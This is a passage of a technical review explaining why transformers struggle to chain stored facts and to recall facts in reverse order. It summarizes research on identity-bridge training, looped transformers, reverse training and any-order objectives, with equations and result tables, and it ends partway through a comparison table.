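The architecture account explains the failure if fine-tuning left the second fact out of the upper layers, but storage order can't be the whole explanation. If models stored facts in random layers, the first fact would be below the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Performance stayed close to chance even when the researchers tried to force the right order in Llama 3 by training the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24.

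*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* suggests that models fail to combine the two facts because the facts are in the wrong format, and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* makes a similar argument. Nothing in fine-tuning makes the model represent "Hay" the same way when it is an answer as when it is part of a question, whereas a well-known name like Scala has appeared in both roles many times.

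The models did better when the two invented facts always appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of chaining, because Russ's name then directly predicts the city's name.

### Linking the two roles of a name

If the format is the problem, a small change to the data might fix it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) added training examples in which the network is given the name of a bridge entity and has to repeat it. With these "identity bridges", several standard transformer designs answered two-hop questions almost perfectly in the simplest setting, even though the training data contained no two-hop questions.

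The researchers explain this with a simplified model in which each input word adds its own score for every possible answer:

$$\text{score}(\text{Ono}) = W_{\text{Imagine, Ono}} + W_{\text{performer, Ono}} + W_{\text{spouse, Ono}}.$$

The relation words only select a type of answer, so the title "Imagine" has to give Ono a higher score than anyone else's spouse. Training on single facts links "Imagine" to Lennon but not to Ono. With the repetition examples, the word "Lennon" comes to raise the scores of both Lennon and Ono. Training tends towards solutions in which related words have similar patterns of scores, so "Imagine", which already raises Lennon's score, comes to raise Ono's too. Lin and colleagues prove that this model succeeds with the repetition examples and fails without them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) also proves that these examples are necessary in a stylized setting.

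This shortcut links "Imagine" directly to Ono instead of chaining two lookups. It works less well when a title has several first-hop relations, because a direct link can't distinguish the performer's spouse from the producer's. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose from one to nine. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of the lost accuracy and also brought the two representations of the bridge entity closer together.

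Pretraining may supply such links for real names, since pretrained models can repeat a word on request. After fine-tuning on single facts, they also assigned more probability to the correct two-hop answer when the prompt left out the first relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of". Some of the 20% success on mixed chains could therefore come from direct links.

### Longer chains and the order of training

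Even when training includes chained questions, models need far more of them to learn longer chains. In the larger dataset used in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, a small GPT-2 model needed 100 times as many questions for four hops as for two. In the smaller dataset, increasing model size to about 770 million parameters didn't change the multiples of the two-hop data needed for longer chains. A pretrained GPT-2 also needed about as many questions as one trained from scratch.

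A curriculum helped much more. When the model trained on two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Even counting the 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, the total was almost nine times lower. Mixing all the questions from the start helped only modestly. The curriculum let the network form the lookups for early hops first and build on them in later stages, instead of having to learn the whole chain at once.

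The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of layers *L* needed for *k* hops, assuming that attention doesn't depend on the starting entity:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

Here *p* is the number of bits per value, *d* the vector length and *H* the number of attention heads. For GPT-2 small at 16 bits, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound can't explain why four hops need more layers than two. The experiments are better evidence that more hops require more layers. On the smaller dataset, the model needed three layers to exceed 90% on two hops, four layers for three hops and five layers for four hops.

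### Coverage made necessary by architecture

A strict architectural limit can't explain the two-hop gap, because further training of the upper layers closed much of it without changing the design. Coverage alone doesn't fully explain it either. In Wang and colleagues' data, the name of a bridge entity and a description of it typically had the same answers to about seven questions. In the Lennon example, the network would learn that Lennon and the performer of "Imagine" have the same birthplace, birth year and so on. A learner that could swap the description for the name could then find the performer's spouse from the single fact about Lennon's spouse. The transformer learns to swap one description for another, but not a description for a name. The name is available from the first layer, while the description is resolved to a person only by layer 5.

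This gap is therefore best described as a lack of training examples that the architecture makes necessary. Because the layers have separate weights, ordinary training has to include a fact as the second hop of some chain before the network can reliably use it there. Adding parameters doesn't supply those examples, which fits the flat results across model sizes in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. A larger corpus probably does supply them for many well-known facts, which may explain part of the improvement in commercial models.

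Storage isn't the only obstacle, since Allen-Zhu's models had trouble with two-hop questions even when the prompt contained the facts. But if the explanation holds for facts recalled from memory, a model should do better on two-hop questions whose second fact already served as a second hop in its training text, even when it recalls all the individual facts equally well. Researchers could test this on a model with public training data.

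## Do networks that reuse their layers close the gap?

If an ordinary transformer fails because its later layers can't look up facts stored in earlier ones, running the early layers again should help. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, does this. It applies one block of layers several times, and the output of each loop becomes the input of the next:

$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta\big(h^{(r)}\big), \qquad D = L \times R.$$

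Here *h*⁽⁰⁾ is the input as a list of vectors, *f* is a block of *L* layers with weights *θ*, *R* is the number of loops and *D* is the effective depth. A four-layer block applied twice has an effective depth of eight. It uses about as much computation as eight ordinary layers but has the parameters of four.

Looping adds sequential steps and also gives every loop access to the same stored facts. In the earlier example, after layer 5 has identified Lennon, a second loop would bring the network back to layer 3, where it stores the fact about his spouse. To tell which change matters, researchers need to compare the looped network with two ordinary networks, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same effective depth.

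### Equal parameters and equal depth

Kohli and colleagues made both comparisons. Their data had the same form as the data in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. It contained 40,000 invented facts, 95% of which also appeared in two-hop training questions. They tested systematic generalization with nearly 2,000 two-hop questions built entirely from the other 5%.

A four-layer network that applied its block once never learned to answer these questions, but networks that applied the same block two, four or eight times did. More loops sped up training, and the four-loop network needed less than a third as many passes through the data as the two-loop one. It also trained in fewer hours, even though each pass took more computation.

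An ordinary eight-layer network got none of the test questions right, although it had the same effective depth as the two-loop network and twice as many layers of weights. Extra steps therefore can't explain the two-loop network's success. Its small number of parameters can't explain it either, because the ordinary four-layer network had just as few. The remaining difference is that the looped network uses the same weights for both hops.

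This is strong evidence that design matters, but ordinary transformers are still capable of the task. An eight-layer network could copy the looped solution exactly by giving its upper four layers the same weights as its lower four. Training doesn't find that solution, so the difficulty is in learning it rather than representing it.

The looped network learned in three stages. It first memorized the training answers, usually without representing the bridge entity in any form the researchers could read. It then began to represent the bridge entity and to answer questions that combined facts in new ways, as long as those facts had appeared in chains. Finally, after nearly mastering those questions, it learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a chain. The ordinary eight-layer network went through only the first two stages.

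For facts that had never appeared in a chain, the bridge entity became readable in the ordinary network only at about layer 7, which left almost no layers for the second lookup. So the network may have failed partly because it finished the first hop too late, not only because of where it had stored the second fact. Looping fixes both problems, so this experiment can't show how much each contributed.

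### More hops than in training

A looped network can also run more loops after training than it did during training. To see whether this helps with longer chains, Kohli and colleagues trained networks on data with 200 entities and ten relations. They started with two-hop questions and added each longer length only when accuracy on the previous one reached 95%.

In an early version of this test, networks trained on up to 40 hops seemed able to answer 80-hop questions. Swapping activations between questions showed that the answers depended mostly on the last few relations, which often narrowed the possible answers so much that the network could ignore the rest of the chain. In the final version, no two entities have the same answer for any given relation, so the last few relations alone don't narrow the possible answers.

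A network trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16. Both did poorly on longer chains when run for the same number of loops as in training. With extra loops at test time, the six-loop network reached 17 hops and the eight-loop network reached 24. Part of this difference came from the longer questions in the eight-loop network's training. When both networks trained on at most 12 hops, they reached 14 and 19 hops, respectively.

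Ordinary networks with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned longer chains than a four-layer one, but shorter chains than looped networks of equal effective depth. They also failed on chains longer than those in their training data. Sequential steps therefore matter for long chains, even though they weren't enough for unfamiliar combinations of facts.

The pace of learning suggests that the looped networks had found a reusable step. One network, trained with a varying number of loops, needed over 1.3 million updates to learn chains of up to four hops. After that, each additional hop took no more than about 8,000 updates. A network that memorized longer chains separately probably would not speed up like this.

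Running too many loops made the answers worse, a problem known as overthinking. The margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer grew with each loop, reached a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so the network had less room for error on the questions that needed the most loops. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline. Kohli and colleagues also got better results by ending the loops when the prediction had stopped changing and confidence was high, since a prediction can stay the same for a while before the network has finished the chain.

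These results depended on the network's starting weights. The researchers set them so that each block initially left its input unchanged, which kept repeated loops stable. With standard starting weights, five runs of the same five-loop network behaved very differently, and one gained nothing from extra loops.

### Graphs, logic and family relations

The benefit of extra loops also depends on the task. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained small looped transformers on three tasks that gave the network less and less help with structure. In the first, the network had to decide whether a path connected two nodes of a graph, and its attention could move only along the graph's edges. In the second, it had to evaluate nested logical expressions, where nearby symbols tend to belong together. In the third, it had to judge whether two people had a stated relation, using shuffled sentences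 about parents and children mixed with irrelevant ones.

| Task | Training range | Looped network beyond that range | Ordinary transformer beyond that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths in a graph | 1–5 hops | 100% up to 8 hops, chance at 10 | 77% at 6 hops, chance from 8 |
| Nested logic | Depth 1–8 | Over 90% at depth 14, 95% on average | 97% on average |
| Family relations | 2–5 steps | About two-thirds right at 6 and 7 steps, near chance at 9 | At most two points better on average |

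Looping clearly improved extrapolation only on the graph task. On the other two tasks, ordinary transformers did slightly better with four to six times as many parameters, so looping saved parameters but didn't close a gap that ordinary networks left open.

The effect of a loop is clearest on the graph task, where each loop can move information across one edge. A six-hop path therefore needs six loops, and with five the network does no better than chance. On nested logic, attention can reach several levels at once, so accuracy rises gradually with the number of loops. On the family task, the network can pick the wrong person at any step. If each step succeeded independently 95% of the time, all five steps of a five-step problem would succeed 77% of the time, and all nine steps of a nine-step problem 63%.

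Chen found no overthinking on nested logic, even with 24 loops. Chen's network has a gate that initially keeps about 88% of the previous state at each loop, which probably helps the network keep an answer once it has found it. Looping therefore does not inevitably cause the decline that Kohli and colleagues saw, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

Scoring the network's answer after every loop made extrapolation worse. A wider network trained on the final answer alone reached 84% accuracy on 10-hop paths, but accuracy fell to chance when Chen gave the average loss across all loops a weight of 10%. Under this training, the network got 69% of 12-hop questions right after one loop, before information from 12 hops away could have reached it. It had apparently learned to guess from features such as how densely connected the graph was. Feedback at every symbol helped Liu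 and colleagues' networks learn parity, but in that task the symbols read so far already determined each answer. Chen's network had to answer in the early loops before it had the necessary information.

### A bridge entity in the wrong form

Access to the same facts doesn't always close the gap. *DiscoLoop* used two separate collections of entities and trained networks on chained questions about only one. A standard looped network with two loops answered 71.1% of new questions about that collection correctly, but only 8.3% of questions about the other.

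The first hop wasn't the problem, because after one loop the network's activations gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 100% in both collections. But the vector that carried this information was not very similar to the one the network uses when the entity's name is in the input (the cosine similarity was 0.33 for the familiar collection and 0.27 for the other). The second loop therefore received a vector quite different from the name vectors it had learned to look up facts from.

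The researchers confirmed this explanation by replacing half of the vector between the two loops with the standard vector for the entity it most strongly predicted. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on both collections without further training, so the network had already stored the second fact where it could use it.

The researchers then built a similar correction into the network, at every position:

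$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_v p_v W_v\Big).$$

Here *p_v* is the probability that the network would give token *v* if it stopped after this loop, *W_v* is that token's input vector, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. If the network is almost certain that the bridge entity is Lennon, the sum is close to the input vector for "Lennon". With this change, the network was nearly perfect on both collections. When the facts were English sentences, it still got about 95% on the unfamiliar collection.

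Kohli and colleagues' networks succeeded without this correction, probably because their test was easier in one respect. Kohli and colleagues held out 5% of the facts at random, so almost every entity still served as a bridge in some training question, whereas no entity in *DiscoLoop*'s second collection did. They also used about seven chained questions per chained fact, compared with two in *DiscoLoop*. Looping removes the need to store each fact twice, but the network may still need training examples to learn to use an entity as a bridge.

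### Training on every word

In most of these experiments, networks were trained to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) repeated the two-collection experiment with facts written as short sentences. A looped network, an ordinary eight-layer network and the *DiscoLoop* design all scored at most 1.2% on the unfamiliar collection with every training method tested.

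Zhang and Chen suspect that the *DiscoLoop* design failed because it adds the decoded prediction back at every position, including the last. There, the second loop can copy the answer from the first, so training puts less pressure on the network to look facts up properly. When they stopped adding the prediction back at the last position, the design scored 97% and 100% in two runs on the original version of the task, which had no sentences.

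Their own design, Baton, puts the decoded bridge entity in a separate slot that only later positions can read. Two of its three variants were almost perfect on the unfamiliar collection when trained on answers alone. When trained on every token, one of the two dropped to 1% or less. The other reached an average peak of 78%, but in every run it ended lower than with answer-only training.

The training objective partly explains why accuracy fell to 1%. In "Imagine's performer's spouse is Ono", the network should work out that the performer is Lennon after reading "Imagine's performer's". But the next word is "spouse", so next-token training trains the network to predict a relation at that position instead of a person. When Zhang and Chen removed this target from the loss, accuracy on the unfamiliar collection peaked at 81–98% in all four runs. It later fell to 13% or less, so the conflicting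 target wasn't the only problem. The peaks are still direct evidence for the part of the architecture account that attributes failure to the training objective, because the same design succeeded or failed depending on what it had to predict.

### Reasoning and stored knowledge after pretraining

Real text is much more varied than these invented sentences, so looping could have a different effect after ordinary pretraining. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained models on 250 billion tokens of text. Their main baseline had 24 separate layers and about 1 billion parameters. The looped models in the table have the same effective depth and use about the same computation per token.

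| Model | Facts from memory | Questions about a passage | Mathematics word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, applied once | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, applied once | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, applied twice | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 layers, applied once | 1.8% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, applied six times | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

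At equal parameters, looping helped with everything, including recalling facts, but took two to six times the computation. At equal computation, the looped models recalled fewer facts than the 24-layer model but did better on simple reasoning, including questions such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, what is d?" The prompt contains all the information needed to answer these questions, so they test how well a model follows links, not whether it can chain facts from memory.

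Saunshi and colleagues also got much of the benefit without sharing weights. They trained the 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed the weights of successive four-layer blocks to be similar. It scored 57.2% on simple reasoning and 36.4% on word problems, and its recall of facts rose slightly to 12.5%. This fits the idea that ordinary transformers can represent the solutions that looped ones learn, but that standard training doesn't favour them. With a weaker penalty, the simple reasoning score was only 42.5%, so the gain depends on the penalty being strong enough.

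Later evidence supports the cost in knowledge more clearly than the gain in reasoning. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with an effective depth of 20 layers and one, two, four or eight loops. They estimated how many ordinary parameters a looped model is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}.$$

*N*_once is the number of parameters used once, *N*_rec is the number in the repeated block, and *r* is the number of loops. The estimate of *φ* was 0.46, where 1 would mean that each extra loop is worth as much as a new block and 0 would mean that extra loops add nothing.

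For example, if an ordinary 20-layer model has 1 billion parameters, a looped version with four single-use layers and a four-layer block applied four times has about 410 million. Looping makes the block perform like one 4^0.46, or about 1.9, times its size. The looped model is therefore equivalent to (4 + 4 × 1.9)/20, or 58%, of the ordinary one. It predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters but takes as much compute to train as the one with 1 billion.

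At equal computation, recall of facts got worse as the number of loops rose, while differences in mathematics and simple reasoning were no larger than the variation between training runs. Schwethelm and colleagues used much less computation than Saunshi and colleagues and measured the loss on correct answers instead of accuracy, so a reasoning advantage could still appear in larger models. The exponent can also change, and it rose to 0.65 with hyper-connections between loops.

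### Larger looped models

Comparisons based on parameters alone make looped models look better than they are. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and apply all their layers four times. After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, they matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. The developers attribute this to the models using knowledge better, not storing more of it. But Gao, Chen and colleagues point out in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) that four loops through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion. This makes matching a 12-billion-parameter model much less surprising.

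Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, give better evidence that Ouro's later loops help it chain facts. They told two Ouro models which box each of four people had and what colour each box contained, then asked for the colour in one person's box. Between the first loop and the third, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 93.8% in the smaller model and from 65.3% to 99.5% in the larger. Both models got at least 95% of the single-fact questions right from the first loop, so the later loops mainly helped them combine facts.

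The researchers then copied the attention queries, which determine what the model looks for, from the third loop into the first. Of the first-loop errors that the third loop had fixed, this corrected 90% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Queries from a different question corrected only 21–24%, about the same as guessing. The later loops therefore seem to redirect the search towards the second fact. On more natural questions, the effect was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one. All the facts were in the prompt, so these results concern sequential steps and not access to stored facts.

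It is less clear that more loops produce step-by-step reasoning in general. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its reasoning scores improved, sometimes dramatically, as it ran for more loops, up to the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model uses. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined the model's activations on arithmetic and found little sign of organized intermediate steps. The model also did much better on school mathematics when it could write out its working.

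Gao and colleagues report that their looped model, with 20 billion parameters, beat an ordinary one with 30 billion. They matched the two on training time, but the looped model did about 1.4 times as much computation per token. It also loops differently, applying each layer twice in a row before moving on to the next. In a smaller model, this order overtook repeating the whole stack after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. But a model that loops this way never returns to layer 3 after layer 5 has identified Lennon, so if it reasons better, the improvement probably comes from the extra steps and not from solving the storage problem.

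## Why are facts learned in one direction hard to recall in the other?

Looping lets a network return to the layer where it stored a fact, but this doesn't help if the network can look the fact up in only one direction, as in the reversal curse. Researchers have narrowed this gap in several ways, and the changes each method makes are the best guide to the cause.

### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on short facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. For a third group of 30, the training data contained both orders in separate documents, so the model could have learned that such facts are reversible. Every fact appeared in at least 30 wordings.

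The third group didn't help. When the name came first in training, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave the exact description 50% of the time, but it never produced the name from the description. After reading a description, it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. The same was true of models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, so a 500-fold increase in size made no detectable difference. A larger dataset and a switch to Meta's Llama-1 didn't help either.

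The results for real people were weaker evidence. Given a parent's name, GPT-4 named the celebrity child on 33% of questions, even with ten tries at each. OpenAI may have lowered that score by training the model to avoid revealing information about individuals. But Llama-1 models had no such training, and they too were much better at naming the parent than the child. Grosse and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they estimated how much training passages influenced a model's answers. Passages that mentioned two things in the tested order had far more influence than passages that mentioned them in the opposite order.

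### Facts that models store but can't recall

By early 2026, the gap on real facts looked much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it after reading the article text that leads up to it, and as recalled only if the model could answer four questions without that text, two in the article's order and two in reverse. For example, the model had to say where Oasis played their first gig and, in reverse, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

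The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 26–34%. Some of these failures are cases of the reversal curse, because a model that answers only the direct questions about a fact isn't counted as recalling it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse.

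GPT-5's 9-point gap on Wikipedia facts isn't comparable with GPT-4's much larger gap on celebrities' parents. Many of those parents are obscure, so few texts name the parent before the celebrity, whereas other documents may well state a Wikipedia fact in the opposite order.

In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it, but the models may have learned only the forward direction. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can recall where Oasis played their first gig and check whether that matches the place in the question. Written reasoning could help in the same way, because the model can list some bands and check each one. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap to 2 points.

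Larger models stored more facts but didn't always recall more. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share encoded but not recalled without reasoning rose to as much as 40%. Part of this rise is automatic, because the smallest model had encoded at most 15% of the facts, so the share it encoded but couldn't recall could not be higher than 15%.

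### Why "A is B" gives no push towards "B is A"

Next-token training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" rewards a model for predicting Pfeiffer after Cruise, but not Cruise after Pfeiffer.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, made this argument precise. In the simplest case, the network is a table of weights in which *Θ* with subscripts *A* and *k* is the score for word *k* after word *A*. One training step on "A, B" with learning rate *η* changes the table by

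$$\Delta\Theta_{A,k} = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[k=B] - p_k\big), \qquad \Delta\Theta_{B,k} = 0.$$

The bracketed term is 1 for word *B* and 0 for every other word, and *p_k* is the probability the network currently assigns to word *k*. With 1,000 equally likely words, the score for *B* after *A* rises by 0.999*η*, and the score for every other word after *A* falls by 0.001*η*. The scores for words after *B* don't change. Training on other facts in both orders can't help, because those facts change only their own rows of the table.

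In real networks, the vectors for different words overlap, so an update for one word slightly affects others. Zhu and colleagues prove that this effect is too small to matter when the vectors are random and long enough. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a one-layer transformer never does better than chance on the reversed fact. A 24-layer transformer behaved the same way after training on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. The same analysis predicts that learning "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" won't make C more likely after A. This may be another reason models fail to chain facts in one step.

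The forward direction does contain the information needed for the reverse one. By the rules of probability,

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

A model that had learned who everyone's mother is could find Pfeiffer's son by checking each person in turn. But that search would be very long for a single forward pass, and next-token training on the forward sentence doesn't reward it.

### Training on reversed text

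The most direct fix is to add the missing order to the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained networks on ordinary text and a backward copy of it. In a toy task, the networks saw every fact in forward order and half of the facts in reverse order as well. They then had to reverse the other half. The table gives their accuracy for names of different lengths.

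| Backward copies added | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Reversed in random segments of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Reversed with names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word-by-word reversal turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". The network then has to convert the reversed name to its normal order, which apparently gets harder as names get longer.

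The gains were much smaller in pretraining. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in both directions could name a celebrity when given a parent's name 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computation on two trillion ordinary tokens. Reversing random segments lowered the average score on standard benchmarks only slightly, from the ordinary model's 49.4% to 48.8%.

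Training on reversed text may help a network recall facts only from some prompts. A network trained on reversed biographies of invented people, with their names kept intact, could name 99% of them from six details but none from a birth date alone. The name comes after all the other details in a reversed biography, so the network learns to predict it from all of them together.

### Predicting tokens in any order

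Another repair changes the objective so that the network learns to predict any part of a text from any other part. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, averaged the loss over random orders *σ* of a text's *D* tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{D}\log p\big(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}\big).$$

Ordinary training uses only the left-to-right order. The researchers approximated the average over all orders by hiding a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and training the network to predict the hidden ones.

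On pairs of invented names, any-order training gave 100% accuracy in both directions, while next-token training gave 100% forward and 0% backward. Hiding a fixed share of tokens, as the older model BERT does, gave only about 20% in each direction, possibly because a fixed share rarely hides all of a long name. Any-order training also recovered 68% of names from birth dates alone, although this dataset had only a tenth as many people as Golovneva and colleagues'. The results were consistent when every objective used the same network design, which is good evidence that the objective caused the differences.

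The any-order objective is harder to learn because a ten-token sentence has more than 3.6 million possible orders. Backward accuracy kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. On questions about real Wikipedia passages, next-token networks scored 14% forward and 4.3% backward. Small any-order networks scored 11% and 7.9%, so the gap shrank partly because forward accuracy fell.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Diffusion Models* introduced LLaDA, which also learns by filling in randomly hidden tokens. In a test on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) reports these results:

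| Model | Next line | Previous line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 points |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% | 6.4 points |

LLaDA's gap is small mostly because it is much worse than Qwen2.5 at producing the next line. It beat Qwen2.5 by only about 4 points at producing the previous line, though it was also trained with less data and computation. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a stronger successor of the same size, but next-token models still dominate the field.

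### One fact or two entries

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary next-token model, on a copy of each fact with some words hidden, followed by the full fact. When the copy hid the name that came first, the model had to predict that name from the rest of the fact. Accuracy on reversed facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities rose from near zero to 45%. When the copies never hid that name, accuracy was 0%. BERT's accuracy also fell from 86.4% to 0% under this restriction, so being able to attend to text in both directions isn't enough for a model to recall facts in reverse.

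The repaired models may have stored each fact twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations from which a model predicted B given A with those from which it predicted A given B, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier couldn't distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from two unrelated facts. The evidence is limited, since the distances came from only 20 facts and a linear test could miss a more complicated connection. Some distance is also natural because the two sets of activations predict different names. But if the models did store each fact twice, a model can close this gap without learning a general procedure for reversing facts.

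Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that transformers fail to bind everything they learn about a person into one representation. The researchers first gave each invented person a single vector, so the network had no names to read or write. With this setup, standard transformers learned to reverse facts that had appeared in only one order. Their mean reciprocal rank was 0.81–0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first and 0.5 would mean it always came second. When the researchers gave each person a two-token name, accuracy was 0.0%.

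It isn't clear why these networks succeeded when Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer network, which also used one token per person, failed. Wang and Sun used far more two-way examples and trained for up to three million steps. More examples can't be the whole explanation, because Coda-Forno and colleagues' next-token network had nearly 20,000 facts in both orders and still scored close to zero.

Wang and Sun suggest that names cause two problems. The network represents a person differently when it reads the name in its lower layers and when it prepares to write the name in its upper ones. A similar mismatch kept the looped networks in *DiscoLoop* from using a bridge entity they had correctly identified. The second problem is that training on one person also alters the network's representation of people with similar names. Suppose *a* and *b* are the vectors for two people, which a layer computes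 from activations *α* and *β*. A training step then changes *a* by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The second term is a change intended for *b*, and it grows with the overlap between the two sets of activations.

To address the first problem, Wang and Sun trained a network to predict a person's vector instead of the name. The network could then reverse many of the facts, but it did worse as they added layers or let more people share part of a name. A memory layer that kept names separate recovered much of this loss. Adding the memory layer to an ordinary transformer didn't help, so the mismatch between reading and writing seems to be the main obstacle. The method isn't ready for ordinary text because it requires knowing where each name is and assumes that every name belongs to only one person.

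### Reversing a fact in the prompt

Transformers can easily reverse a fact that is in their prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put all the facts about the invented celebrities in a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it reversed them almost perfectly. When the model was instead fine-tuned on the same facts, its accuracy was near zero, which is worse than guessing among the four names in each test, because it always chose names that had been answers during training.

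Attention can explain the difference. When the prompt contains "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", attention can copy information about Barrington into the vectors for the film's title. When a later question mentions the film, attention can match the title to its earlier appearance in the prompt and retrieve her name from there. This requires no change to the weights, so it doesn't matter which direction training on that fact would have rewarded.

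This rules out the idea that a transformer can't carry out a reversal or doesn't recognize that the relation is reversible. It leaves open how training stores facts in the weights.

Lampinen and colleagues also used the model's ability to reverse facts in the prompt to improve its training data. They had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training facts, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on reversed facts rose to about the same level as when the facts were in the prompt.

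Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger set of related facts. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" might also learn that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are a type of bird. This fits the coverage account, since related facts can supply some of the evidence that the reversed sentence would have provided.

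### How far the limit is architectural

Ordinary transformers can learn to reverse facts without training on reversed examples. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". The same kind of repetition examples helped networks chain facts. With the added sentences, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters reversed up to 50% of the facts, compared with almost none without them.

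Their explanation is that training favours weight tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be lower when the rows resemble one another. Here is a simplified table for one couple, without the relation words:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ x & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are for reading "Alice" and "Bob", and the columns are the scores for predicting "Alice" and "Bob". The forward fact sets the top-right entry, the repetition examples set the two diagonal entries, and *x* is the reversed fact. For *x* between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is

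$$\sqrt{x^2 - 2x + 5}.$$

The norm falls from 2.24 at *x* = 0 to 2 at *x* = 1, so minimizing it fills in the reversed fact. If training fixes only the top-right entry, the norm is smallest when all the other entries are zero, and the model never learns the reversal. Ma and colleagues prove a fuller version of this result for a one-layer transformer, assuming that it already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites.

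The table lists four repairs that kept an ordinary next-token transformer. The tests differ, so the scores don't rank the methods.

| Added to the training data | Model | Reversal accuracy before | Reversal accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward copies in random segments (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B | 0% | 99% |
| Copies with the first name hidden (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B | Near 0% | 45% |
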